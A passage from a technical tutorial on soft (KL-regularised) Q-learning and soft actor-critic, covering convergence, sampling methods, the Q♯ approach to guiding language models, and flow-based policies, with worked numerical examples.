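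An operation that shrinks the largest difference in this way is called a contraction with factor γ. If γ is below 1, exactly one table satisfies the equation, and repeated backups approach it from any starting point. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes at most 44 backups when γ is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. The temperature and the base distribution do not affect this guarantee.

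The contraction also gives a stopping rule. If a backup changes no entry by more than δ, the table was within δ/(1−γ) of the solution before that backup. With γ = 0.99 and a largest change of 0.01, the error could be as large as 1, so a table that has almost stopped changing can still be far from correct.

Haarnoja and colleagues use this proof for continuous actions, where an integral replaces the sum. They assume the values are bounded and the integral of exp(Q/τ) over actions is finite. Under an entropy bonus, that integral can be infinite if the actions are unbounded. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it replaces the integral with an average of exp(Q/τ) under the base distribution, which is always finite when the values are bounded.

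### Learning from samples

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn from the steps it takes. Fox and colleagues' G-learning algorithm keeps a table and updates one entry at a time. It works as follows, in terms of rewards and τ.

1. In state s, take an action a, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Compute the target y = r + γτ log Σ π0(b|s′) exp(Q(s′,b)/τ). If the episode has ended, y is just r.
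3. Replace Q(s,a) with (1−α)Q(s,a) + αy, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1.
4. Continue from s′.

Suppose the next state is the earlier three-action example at τ = 1, where the soft value is 1.446. With a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1.80. Ordinary Q-learning would use the best next action, whose value is 3, and get a target of 3.20. Averaging over the base distribution would give 1.68. If the current entry is 1 and α is 0.1, G-learning raises it to 1.08.

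Fox and colleagues prove that, at a fixed temperature, the table converges to the correct soft Q-values with probability 1. The conditions are as follows:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the noise in the targets is too.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

A constant learning rate breaks the last condition because the estimates never stop fluctuating. A rate of 1/n², where n counts the visits to an entry, breaks it too, because the total movement is limited and the entry may never reach its correct value. Fox and colleagues use a rate of 1/n^0.8, which meets the condition.

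The second condition need not cover actions with zero base probability, because they contribute nothing to any soft value. A Boltzmann policy eventually selects every other action, but at a low temperature this may take a billion visits. Since the target depends only on the observed reward and next state, G-learning can gather data with a different policy that explores more.

A target that spans two or more steps restricts which data the agent can use without bias. This target sums the observed rewards, subtracts the penalty at each later state, and adds the discounted soft value of the last state reached. Schulman and colleagues note that it is unbiased only if the agent drew its actions from the Boltzmann policy. Old data from a different policy therefore bias the longer target, but not the one-step target.

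### Neural networks and continuous actions

When a robot's joint angles are continuous, it has too many possible actions to sum over. Deep soft Q-learning, by Haarnoja and colleagues, estimates the sum from a sample of actions, and it uses a neural network instead of a table to represent the soft Q-values.

1. Act in the environment and store each transition in a large memory.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions. For each next state, draw M actions from a proposal distribution q.
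3. Estimate the soft value as τ log of the average of π0(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)/q(b) over these M actions.
4. Add the reward to γ times this estimate to get the target, and adjust the Q-network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target.
5. Train a second network to draw actions from the new policy.

An older copy of the Q-network, refreshed at intervals, computes the targets, so they do not change with every update. Haarnoja and colleagues use a uniform base distribution, which removes π0 from step 3.

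The choice of q strongly affects how many samples the estimate needs. If q is exactly the Boltzmann policy, π0(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)/q(b) equals the normalising constant Z for every action, so a single sample gives the exact soft value. A uniform q is easy to use but inefficient when actions have many dimensions, because few samples land where the values are high. Haarnoja and colleagues suggest starting with uniform samples and switching to the action-drawing network later, because the probability density of that network's actions often cannot be computed early in training.

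Sampling from the base can also estimate the soft value poorly. In the three-action example at τ = 0.1, the soft value is 2.540, and nearly all of it comes from action 3, which has a base probability of 0.01. A sample of 32 actions misses action 3 about 72% of the time, and the estimate is then at most 2. If action 3 appears once, the estimate is 2.65. The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its noise makes the logarithm too low in expectation, so small samples tend to underestimate the soft value.

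Soft actor-critic avoids the exponential. Its critic, the network that estimates Q-values, scores the next state by the actor's own performance there. For a uniform base, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives this value as the actor's expected Q-value plus the temperature times the actor's entropy. For a general base, the critic draws an action b from the actor and uses Q(b) − τ log[π(b)/π0(b)].

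| Method | Estimate of the next state's soft value | Actions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| G-learning | τ log Σ π0(b) exp(Q(b)/τ) | all of them |
| Deep soft Q-learning | τ log of the average of π0(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)/q(b) | a sample from q |
| Soft actor-critic | average of Q(b) − τ log[π(b)/π0(b)] | a sample from the actor |

Soft actor-critic's average is lower than the soft value by exactly τ times the actor's divergence from the Boltzmann policy, by the same identity that proved the Boltzmann policy optimal. The critic therefore evaluates the current actor, and the two networks have to improve together. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating between the two updates works when both are exact. If the critic has the correct soft Q-values for the current policy, then the Boltzmann policy built from them has soft Q-values at least as high for every state and action.

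None of these guarantees carries over fully to neural networks. Unlike changing one entry of a table, adjusting a network to fit one state also changes its estimates elsewhere, and the fitting step can undo the contraction.

### Why later penalties matter

A small example shows what the soft Bellman equation adds. An agent first chooses left or right, receives no reward for that choice, and then chooses among ten actions. After left, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0. After right, all ten give 0.9. The base distribution is uniform at both steps, τ is 0.2, and there is no discounting.

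On the right, every action is equally good, so the agent can follow the base at no cost, and the soft value is 0.9. On the left, it is

V(left) = 0.2 × log[(exp(1/0.2) + 9)/10] = 0.551

On the left, the policy chooses the rewarded action 94% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.943, higher than on the right. But concentrating on one of the ten actions puts it 1.96 nats from the base, for a penalty of 0.39. The soft policy therefore goes right 85% of the time.

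If the agent puts ordinary Q-values into the same exponential, it goes left 62% of the time, because the best reward is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. These Q-values leave out the penalty the agent will incur at the second step.

| First step uses | Goes right | Expected reward | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-values | 85% | 0.906 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary Q-values | 38% | 0.927 | 0.677 |

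Both rows use the same policy at the second step. Soft Q-values give a better penalised score but a lower reward. They are the right choice if the penalty measures something the designer cares about, such as staying close to trusted behaviour. If the penalty is only meant to help training, the agent gives up reward without any benefit in return. The soft policy starts to favour left when the temperature falls below about 0.043.

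### When precision is expensive

The left branch is a small version of any task that requires precision. If only a fraction w of the base's probability falls on actions that succeed, and success earns a reward of R, the soft value at low temperatures is about R − τ log(1/w). The penalty adds up over steps, so a ten-step manoeuvre with w = 0.01 at each step loses about 9.2 units of reward at τ = 0.2. A policy that maximises the penalised score will avoid the manoeuvre unless its reward is larger than that.

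Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why soft actor-critic fails on some control problems. In their simplest example, actions range from −1 to 1 and the temperature is 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good state, second actions within 0.1 of zero give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1.

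The −20 has almost no effect, because in the good state the Boltzmann policy picks a successful action nearly every time. But the successful actions cover only a tenth of the range, which lowers the good state's soft value by log 10 = 2.30, to about −1.30. The bad state's soft value is −1, so the exact Boltzmann policy goes there about 58% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the problem, the average first action settled in the middle of the bad half. PPO, their comparison without a maximum-entropy objective, learned to go to the good state.

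They also prove that, for any state in any decision problem with continuous actions, inserting extra states after it can make the maximum-entropy policy there follow any chosen distribution, without changing which policy earns the most reward. Each inserted state offers one range of actions that continues as before and another that ends the episode, and the widths of these ranges set the state's soft value. Doing this at every state can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. This doesn't contradict the earlier limit on lost reward, because the base probability of the best actions can be as small as the construction requires. Finding out how often such failures occur takes experiments, because the theorem shows only that they are possible.

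Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with PPO on simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by setting the speed of each rotor, and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned the quadrotor task quickly with simplified physics but failed every time with realistic physics. It did much better than PPO at controlling a two-link arm, controlling a hopping robot, and navigating around a wall.

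Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in many ways besides the entropy term, so Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at single states. In one, the vehicle was about to leave its path, and the soft Q-values were highest for an action that steered it further away. A second network, trained on the same data without the entropy term, gave its highest values to a small group of actions that braked and steered back. The researchers then changed soft actor-critic to use the second network's values wherever the two networks' values differed greatly, which mostly corrected its behaviour on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. This is better evidence against the entropy term than the comparison with PPO, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. They do not recommend the fix as a practical method, since measuring the difference means evaluating actions across the whole range, which is unrealistic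 in high dimensions.

The entropy term also explains some of the successes. In one state of the hopping task, leaning forward had a high soft value, although its plain value was low at that stage of training. Leaning forward made higher rewards possible later.

For tasks like the quadrotor, two changes could reduce the penalty on precision in the formula R − τ log(1/w). One is to lower the temperature τ, though this also reduces exploration. The other is to replace the uniform base with one centred on a controller that already works fairly well, which raises w.

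### Q-learning as a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises the expected return, instead of choosing actions from learned Q-values. Schulman and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning is equivalent to a policy-gradient method under certain conditions.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single step. The Boltzmann formula can be turned around to express the Q-value through the policy:

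Q(a) = V + τ log[π(a)/π0(a)]

Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error ½(Q(a) − r)². Suppose the actions come from the current Boltzmann policy. Let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The average gradient of the error is

E[(∇V + τ∇log π(a)) × (V + τ log[π(a)/π0(a)] − r)]

The average of ∇log π(a) is zero, because probabilities always sum to one, so V drops out when τ∇log π(a) multiplies the second bracket. What remains of that product is −τ∇J, where J is the expected reward minus τ times the divergence from the base. The other product, with ∇V, is the gradient of ½(V − T)², where T is the current value of J held fixed. Altogether,

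gradient of the squared error = −τ∇J + ∇½(V − T)²

Moving against this gradient therefore both raises the penalised reward and fits V to it, as policy-gradient methods with a learned value function do. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to many steps by replacing r with multi-step returns. They also show that if V stays fixed and the Q-values move only a fraction of the way to their targets, the update is a natural policy gradient, which measures an update's size by how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

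The equivalence holds only on average and only for data from the current policy, so it doesn't cover a Q-learner that trains on old data. It also fixes the weight on the value error at 1/τ times the weight on the policy term. At the common setting of τ = 0.01, that weight is 100, which made both methods unstable when Schulman and colleagues tested them. A weight of 0.5 worked well for the policy-gradient method. After they rescaled the two terms, the methods' learning curves were almost identical on most of the Atari games they tried, with three runs per game.

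Many policy-gradient programs add an entropy bonus for the current step but leave later bonuses out of the return, the same omission as using ordinary Q-values in the left-right example. In the Atari tests, including the later bonuses gave the same or slightly better results. The difference may have been small because the temperature was low. Schulman and colleagues saw a larger difference when they changed the targets in ordinary Q-learning. Adding an entropy bonus improved the results a little, while adding a KL penalty from the uniform base made them worse, probably because the bonus favours longer episodes. These comparisons had only two runs per game, so they are weak evidence about soft Q-learning itself, but they are a good reason to check which version a program uses.

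### Consistency along a path

The relation between Q-values and the policy leads to another way of learning. At the optimum,

τ log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] = Q(s,a) − V(s)

If the next state is certain, then Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′), and therefore

V(s) = r − τ log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] + γV(s′)

Making the same substitution for V(s′) and each later state gives an equation for a whole path. The soft value at the start equals the discounted sum of rewards minus log-ratio penalties, plus the discounted soft value at the end. This equation, called path consistency, holds for every path, including those the optimal policy would rarely take. In the left-right example, the soft value at the start is 0.79.

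| Path | Reward | First penalty | Second penalty | Reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the paying action | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Left, then another action | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.55 | 0.79 |
| Right, then any action | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The penalty is negative when the policy takes an action less often than the base does. The policy makes actions with poor outcomes less likely by exactly the amount that balances the equation.

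Schulman and colleagues describe an algorithm by Nachum and colleagues that trains a policy and a value function together by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The equation holds no matter how the actions were chosen, so the algorithm can learn from long stretches of old data without the bias that a multi-step target would introduce. It also adjusts the soft values at both ends of the path, whereas Q-learning treats the later value as fixed.

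If transitions are random, the equation holds only on average over next states. The expected squared mismatch then includes the variance of V(s′), which the learner can reduce by making its values artificially similar across states. An accurate value function can therefore have a higher loss than a flattened one.

### The shortcut for text generation

When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is certain because it is the old text with the token added. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and there is no discounting. These features make the soft values much easier to learn.

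Start from the definition of V and divide by τ before taking the exponential:

exp(V(s)/τ) = Σ π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

Since Q(s,a) = r + V(s′), each term becomes π0(a|s) exp(r/τ) exp(V(s′)/τ). Now replace exp(V(s′)/τ) by the same kind of sum, and repeat until the response ends. The base probabilities multiply into the probability of the whole continuation, and the rewards add up in the exponent. The result is

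V(s) = τ log E[exp(R/τ)], with the rest of the response drawn from the base

R is the total reward from s onwards. The right-hand side does not involve the optimal policy, so one can estimate the soft value of s from the average of exp(R/τ) over many completions sampled from the base model, without needing values at later positions. The formula for Q is the same, except that the next token is given.

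If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a single number is enough. Let p be the probability that the base model reaches a correct answer from s. Then

V(s) = τ log[1 + p(exp(1/τ) − 1)]

At τ = 0.1, a prefix from which the base model succeeds 5% of the time has a soft value of 0.70, and one from which it succeeds 50% of the time has a soft value of 0.93. The optimal policy multiplies each token's base probability by a factor almost proportional to p, as long as p is well above exp(−1/τ), which is 0.000045 at this temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy becomes the base model conditioned on success. It produces only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model.

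Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, turn the formula into an algorithm. They leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a smaller model to predict the reward the base model will get when it continues from each prefix. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the smaller model learns p. During generation, its predictions are used to reweight the base model's next-token probabilities.

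1. Start a response with the current reweighted policy, and stop at a random position.
2. Let the base model finish the response, and record the reward.
3. Add every position after the switch to the dataset, labelled with that reward.
4. Retrain the small model on all the data so far, and repeat.

The base has to finish each response because the formula averages over the base's completions. The reweighted policy generates the beginning so that the small model also learns about prefixes the finished policy will produce. The targets never change during training, which avoids the instability of learning one estimate from another. Because p doesn't depend on the temperature τ, the user can change τ without retraining.

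Earlier methods, including controlled decoding, put the base model's ordinary expected reward into the exponential instead of the soft value. Zhou and colleagues show how this fails in an example with two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is only 0.05. If the base model takes each branch half the time, controlled decoding at τ = 0.1 goes left 62% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature falls. But after going right, an optimised policy would get the reward of 1 more often than the base model does. The soft value of the right branch, which accounts for this, is 0.70, and the optimal policy goes right more than 99% of the time.

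Controlled decoding leaves out the chance to act better than the base later. This is the reverse of the mistake in the left-right example, where ordinary optimal values left out the penalty for acting precisely later. The soft value includes both that chance and that penalty.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on 500 competition problems from MATH. They used a model with 1 billion parameters to guide 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with τ = 0.1. The accuracies are for a single answer to each problem.

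| Test and base model | Base accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s clearest advantage over controlled decoding is its lower divergence, which is at most half as large in every row. Its accuracy is also higher in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. However, an accuracy near 45% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these differences is convincing on its own.

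The small model can also guide a much larger one. A guide with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a guide with 3 billion raised it to 64.1%. The gain on the older Llama 3 was about 1 point, and the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers fell slightly.

Some of the benefit comes from training details. On a validation set from MATH, predicting the probability of success gave 67.4%, compared with 65.4% for a version trained with squared error. A second round of data collection raised the result to 68.5%. The best design scores each candidate token separately, which takes more computation per token than scoring the whole vocabulary at once.

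Zhou and colleagues also tried a path-finding puzzle in which a pretrained model picks the first step at random and then follows that branch to its end. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, did not correct this behavior, and neither did two methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers. Q♯ solved nearly all the puzzles, but so did controlled decoding. The result therefore supports guiding a fixed model with learned values, but it doesn't show that soft values work better than ordinary ones.

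The coverage problem remains with this formula. If the base model almost never solves a problem, the small model has almost nothing to learn from. Zhou and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm converges if the small model can represent the true reward distribution. But the general bound on its error contains a factor that, for rewards between 0 and 1, can reach exp(1/τ), or about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

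Path consistency offers a way to do without the second model. For a finished response y to a prompt x, it reduces to

V(x) = R(y) − τ log[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)]

Because V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, the difference in reward between two responses must equal τ times the difference between their log ratios. A developer can train the language model directly to satisfy this equation, and its log-probabilities then serve as the Q-values. Schulman and colleagues built their Q-function the same way for the Atari tests, as V plus τ log π.

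### Why the shortcut fails when transitions are random

The derivation replaced exp(Q(s,a)/τ) with exp(r/τ) exp(V(s′)/τ), which is valid only if s′ is certain. If s′ is uncertain, the correct soft Q-value is r + E[V(s′)], with an ordinary average over next states. The replacement instead gives r + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)], which is larger whenever the next state's value is uncertain and equal otherwise.

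An agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.8 and a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The two actions have equal base probabilities, and τ = 0.1. The gamble's expected value is 0.5, so the correct policy takes the sure payment 95% of the time. The shortcut gives the gamble a value of 0.93, and the resulting policy takes the sure payment only 21% of the time. As the temperature falls, the shortcut's value for the gamble approaches 1, the best possible outcome. At high temperatures, the error is about the variance of the outcome divided by 2τ, so it shrinks as τ rises.

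The error arises because the shortcut treats chance outcomes as if the agent could control them. Reweighting whole trajectories by exp(R/τ) makes good actions more likely, but it also makes good coin flips more likely, with the same penalty of τ per nat. This was valid in Todorov's linearly solvable problems because the controller chose the transition probabilities directly, whereas an agent facing a real coin can choose only whether to bet.

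When a model writes a single response, the only randomness comes from its own choice of tokens. In a conversation or a tool call, the user's reply or the tool's output also becomes part of the state, and the model doesn't choose it. The soft Bellman equation still applies, with the exponential average over the model's own tokens and an ordinary average over outside text. The learner then needs value estimates at the points where outside text arrives, and it no longer has the fixed targets that made training simple.

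A noisy reward causes the same error even in a single response. Suppose a grader accepts any given wrong answer at random 5% of the time. The answer's expected reward is 0.05, but its soft value at τ = 0.1, computed as τ log E[exp(R/τ)] over the grader's verdicts, is 0.70. Grading each response several times and averaging the rewards before taking the exponential reduces the error.

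## Drawing actions from the learned distribution

Once the values are learned, the Boltzmann formula gives every action a weight, and the policy picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. For a short list of actions, the program can do this easily and exactly by dividing each weight by the total and drawing a random number between 0 and 1. In the three-action example at τ = 1, a number below 0.448 selects action 1, a number between 0.448 and 0.953 selects action 2, and anything higher selects action 3.

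The normalising constant is the sum of the weights of all possible actions, so it becomes harder to compute as the number of actions grows. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has 10 million possible actions, and a body with 17 such joints has 10¹⁷. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no computer can add up that many weights.

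The normalizing constant cancels from the ratio of two actions' probabilities, so the actions can be compared without computing it. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly proposes a change to the current action and uses this ratio to accept or reject it. After enough steps, the result is close to a draw from the policy. Haarnoja and colleagues ruled the method out for control because a robot can't run a long chain before every movement.

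### Reweighting one token at a time

Text has a structure that makes exact sampling possible if the soft values are right. At each position, the program multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by exp(Q/τ), divides by their sum over the vocabulary, and draws a token. Each token then has probability π0(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ). When the reward comes only at the end, Q(s,a) before the last token is just the soft value of the text with that token added. Multiplying the probabilities along a response y to a prompt x therefore cancels every soft value in between:

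π(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp((R(y) − V(x))/τ)

This is the Boltzmann policy over whole responses. V(x) still contains the sum over 10⁵⁰⁰ texts, but the learner has already estimated that sum.

When the values are estimates, they don't cancel exactly. Suppose the value used to choose a token is 0.05 higher than the soft value computed from the estimates at the next position. At τ = 0.1, this multiplies the response's probability by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Ten such mismatches in the same direction multiply it by about 148.

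Scoring the whole vocabulary can take a lot of computation, so a program may reweight only the base model's most likely tokens and drop the rest. If the kept tokens have total probability m under the Boltzmann policy, the truncated policy diverges from the Boltzmann policy by exactly log(1/m) nats. Suppose the base model succeeds 0.1% of the time after any of the usual tokens and 90% of the time after a rare token with base probability 0.0001. At τ = 0.1, the Boltzmann policy chooses the rare token 8% of the time, but the truncated policy never does. The divergence is only 0.08 nats, even though truncation removes by far the best continuation.

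### Choosing among candidates from the base

A program that can score complete actions but can't list them all can use the base as a source of candidates.

1. Draw N actions from the base.
2. Give each the weight exp(Q/τ).
3. Choose one candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

The base probability doesn't appear in the weight because the first step has already accounted for it. With N = 1 the method returns the base, and as N grows it approaches the Boltzmann policy. How fast it does so depends on the temperature. In the three-action example, it chooses action 3, whose base probability is 1%, this often:

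| Candidates | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 94.9% |
| Boltzmann policy | 4.7% | 99.9% |

The method can only choose from its N candidates, and the chance that a given action is among them is at most N times its base probability. The density ratio, which is an action's probability under the method divided by its base probability, therefore can't exceed N. The Boltzmann policy has a ratio of 4.7 for action 3 at τ = 1 and about 100 at τ = 0.1, so reproducing it takes at least 5 candidates in the first case and about 100 in the second. If a model answers correctly once in a million attempts, 1,000 candidates raise its success rate to at most 0.1%.

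Rejection sampling removes the error but requires a known upper limit on the values. It draws an action from the base, accepts it with probability exp((Q − limit)/τ), and repeats until it accepts one. The accepted action is an exact draw from the Boltzmann policy, so limited coverage makes sampling slower but not less accurate. In the example, with the limit at 3, sampling takes 4.7 tries on average at τ = 1 and about 100 at τ = 0.1.

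Errors in the values also affect the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies*, draw candidate actions from the previous policy and train a new one to imitate the better ones. They warn that noisy value estimates can make exponential weights unstable, so they weight each action by how far its value exceeds the average and give zero weight to actions below average. These weights are more stable, but the reweighted distribution is no longer a Boltzmann policy.

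### A network trained to draw actions

Haarnoja and colleagues moved most of the computation for sampling into training. Their sampling network takes the state and Gaussian noise and outputs an action, so drawing an action takes a single pass. They train the network with Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a group of samples toward a target distribution.

1. Pass several noise vectors through the network to get actions a₁, …, a_M for the same state.
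2. For each action a, compute the direction Δ(a), the average over i of κ(aᵢ,a)∇Q(aᵢ) + τ∇κ(aᵢ,a).
3. Adjust the network's weights so that its outputs move in these directions.

The gradients are with respect to aᵢ. The kernel κ measures how close two actions are, falling from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The first term moves actions towards higher values, and the second pushes neighbouring actions away from each other, more strongly at higher temperatures. If the base distribution is smooth but not uniform, ∇Q(aᵢ) becomes ∇Q(aᵢ) + τ∇log π0(aᵢ). The normalising constant doesn't appear because its gradient is zero.

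Without the second term, the outputs would all move to a peak in the values. The method would then closely resemble deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older algorithm that learns one action per state.

The approximation has errors because the group of samples is finite, the network may not be flexible enough, and the result depends on the kernel's width. With a Gaussian kernel, distant actions barely affect each other, so if the distribution has two widely separated peaks, the update may do little to correct the share of samples at each.

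### What soft Q-learning did in 2017

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the sampler on a point that moves in a plane with four goals placed symmetrically around it. The maximum-entropy policy should go to each goal equally often. Their policy produced paths to all four goals, while DDPG learned to go to only one, selected at random.

Two further experiments tested whether keeping several options open helps exploration. In one, a simulated snake earned reward for swimming quickly in either direction, plus a larger reward for crossing a finish line in front of it. The snake ended up swimming forward in every soft Q-learning run and in 80% of DDPG runs. In the other, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages in a maze, one of them blocked further along. The robot found the open passage in every soft Q-learning run and in 60% of DDPG runs. Both algorithms also added exploration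 noise to their actions, so DDPG's actions were partly random too.

In the pretraining experiment, Haarnoja and colleagues first rewarded the same robot for speed in any direction, and it learned to pick a direction at random and run. They then trained it further in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped one. It learned these tasks faster than DDPG did from scratch, averaged over ten runs. Pretraining with DDPG worked poorly because the robot learned to run in one arbitrary direction, which was often wrong for the new task.

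These results are dated, because DDPG is a weak baseline by current standards and soft actor-critic has replaced the Stein sampler with a much simpler actor.

### The Gaussian actor and the peaks it misses

Soft actor-critic's actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian for each state, draws a sample from it, and passes the sample through a tanh function to keep the action within the permitted range. Sampling is fast and the density has a simple formula. Training minimises KL(π‖π\*), the actor's divergence from the Boltzmann policy. The Boltzmann policy's normalising constant adds the same term for every actor, so it drops out of the gradient.

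This is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the actor's own actions, not the target's. Actions the actor never takes contribute nothing to the average, however good they are. Suppose the Boltzmann policy has two equal peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of about 16 nats, because it puts much of its probability on the bad actions in the middle, so training favours matching a single peak.

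Ignoring one of two equal peaks lowers the penalised score by only 0.69τ, which may hardly matter for a finished policy but can matter a lot during training. If the actor settles on a peak that holds 1% of the target's probability, its divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. But the actor estimates its gradient from its own samples, and none of them land near the better peak, so the gradient doesn't move the actor towards it.

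### How closely the actor can follow its target

The target also moves. Soft actor-critic usually takes one or a few gradient steps towards the current Boltzmann policy before the value estimates change. Zorba and Valko (2026), in *An Analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, prove bounds on how far the actor lags behind. They make these assumptions:

- The Gaussian has a fixed spread, and its mean is a linear function of fixed features of the state.
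- The critic's error is below a known limit for every state and action, and its estimates vary smoothly with the action.
- The actor takes one exact gradient step per iteration, with no sampling noise.
- The starting states cover every direction in the features, and the states that the optimal policy visits are not too rare among them.

Even then, the fitting problem can have several local optima. Zorba and Valko give a condition under which it has only one. For an action a between −1 and 1, they measure the curvature of the values by (1 − a²)Q″(a) − 2aQ′(a). If the absolute value of this expression stays below a constant smaller than 2τ for every a, the fitting problem is strongly convex. For actions with several dimensions, the condition uses a matrix version of the expression.

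Integrating the expression shows that this condition limits the variation in values along any one action dimension to less than 4τ log 2, or about 2.8τ. The Boltzmann policy's highest density along that dimension is then less than 16 times its lowest. A target with one sharp peak violates the condition, as does a target with two sharp peaks and almost nothing between them. The theorem therefore covers fairly flat targets, but not the ones that make a Gaussian actor miss good actions.

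Zorba and Valko compare the usual Boltzmann target with a mirror-descent target, which moves only part of the way from the previous target to the Boltzmann policy. The mirror-descent target is proportional to the previous target raised to the power 1 − τλ, multiplied by exp(λQ). At λ = 1/τ, it becomes the Boltzmann target. This is the earlier update that penalizes distance from both an original and a previous policy, with the original policy set to uniform.

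The tracking error at each iteration is the square root of the actor's excess divergence over the best Gaussian available. For n iterations with step size h, the bounds on its average are proportional to

- (1/(hn) + λ/h²)^¼ for the mirror-descent target;
- (1/(hn) + (1/τ + χλ)/h²)^¼ for the Boltzmann target, where χλ is the rate at which the stored experience changes.

Both bounds improve with more iterations. A small λ reduces what remains of the first, but the 1/τ in the second always stays, because a change in the values changes the target's log-probabilities by that amount divided by τ. A small λ also slows learning. With the best compromise, the gap between the best policy found and the optimum after N iterations is a term proportional to N^(−1/5), plus errors from the critic and the Gaussian. Halving that term takes 32 times as many iterations.

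These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that an actor with the Boltzmann target fails to track it as the values change. The proof allows for the largest possible change in the values at every iteration, but in practice the changes may shrink as learning settles. Zorba and Valko's experiments use small artificial problems whose values can be computed exactly, and they don't test how well soft actor-critic's actor tracks its target on a robot.

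### Flow and diffusion policies

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced the Gaussian with generative models like those that produce images. A flow policy starts from random noise and moves it through a learned velocity field until it becomes an action. A diffusion policy produces an action by removing noise in stages. Both can represent distributions with several separate peaks, but drawing an action takes several steps, and the density used in the entropy term is hard to compute.

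*DEFlow* (Ageev, Tang and colleagues, 2026) changes how the flow takes its steps. The usual method, explicit Euler, uses the velocity at the current point. DEFlow uses implicit Euler, which takes the velocity at the next point, so it has to solve an equation to find that point. Ageev and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fixed field that pulls a point x towards 0.8 with velocity −8(x − 0.8). Two steps of length 0.5 multiply the starting distance from 0.8 by 9 with explicit Euler and by 0.04 with implicit Euler. When they used this field, without any learning, to position a simulated robot arm, explicit Euler hit the target in 1.7% of 640 trials and implicit Euler in 97.8%.

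DEFlow normally takes four steps and solves for all of them together. Its density comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log π(a) = log p(z) + Σ log |det(I − Jₖ/T)| − correction for the tanh

Here z is the starting noise, T is the number of steps, and Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity at step k. Each determinant accounts for how much its step stretches or squeezes the space of actions. The formula is exact if the solver is exact. Among the methods Ageev and colleagues compare, the diffusion policy DIME instead uses a lower bound on the entropy, and another method doesn't use a density.

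One test of DEFlow used a harder version of the four-goal problem, in which the agent must also make a precise docking move on arrival. The score is the expected fraction of the four goals completed at least once in four attempts. A policy that always succeeds at the same goal scores 0.25, and one that always succeeds and chooses goals uniformly at random scores 0.684. DEFlow averaged 0.66 to 0.67 with a loose docking tolerance and 0.55 to 0.59 with a tight one, about 10% better on average than the strongest alternative. Under the tight tolerance its runs varied widely, with standard deviations above 0.11, and the averages cover only runs that finished.

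Soft actor-critic's scores included 0.376 and 0.428, so it too reached more than one goal. A policy that is Gaussian in each state can still take different routes, because small random moves near the start can lead to different goals.

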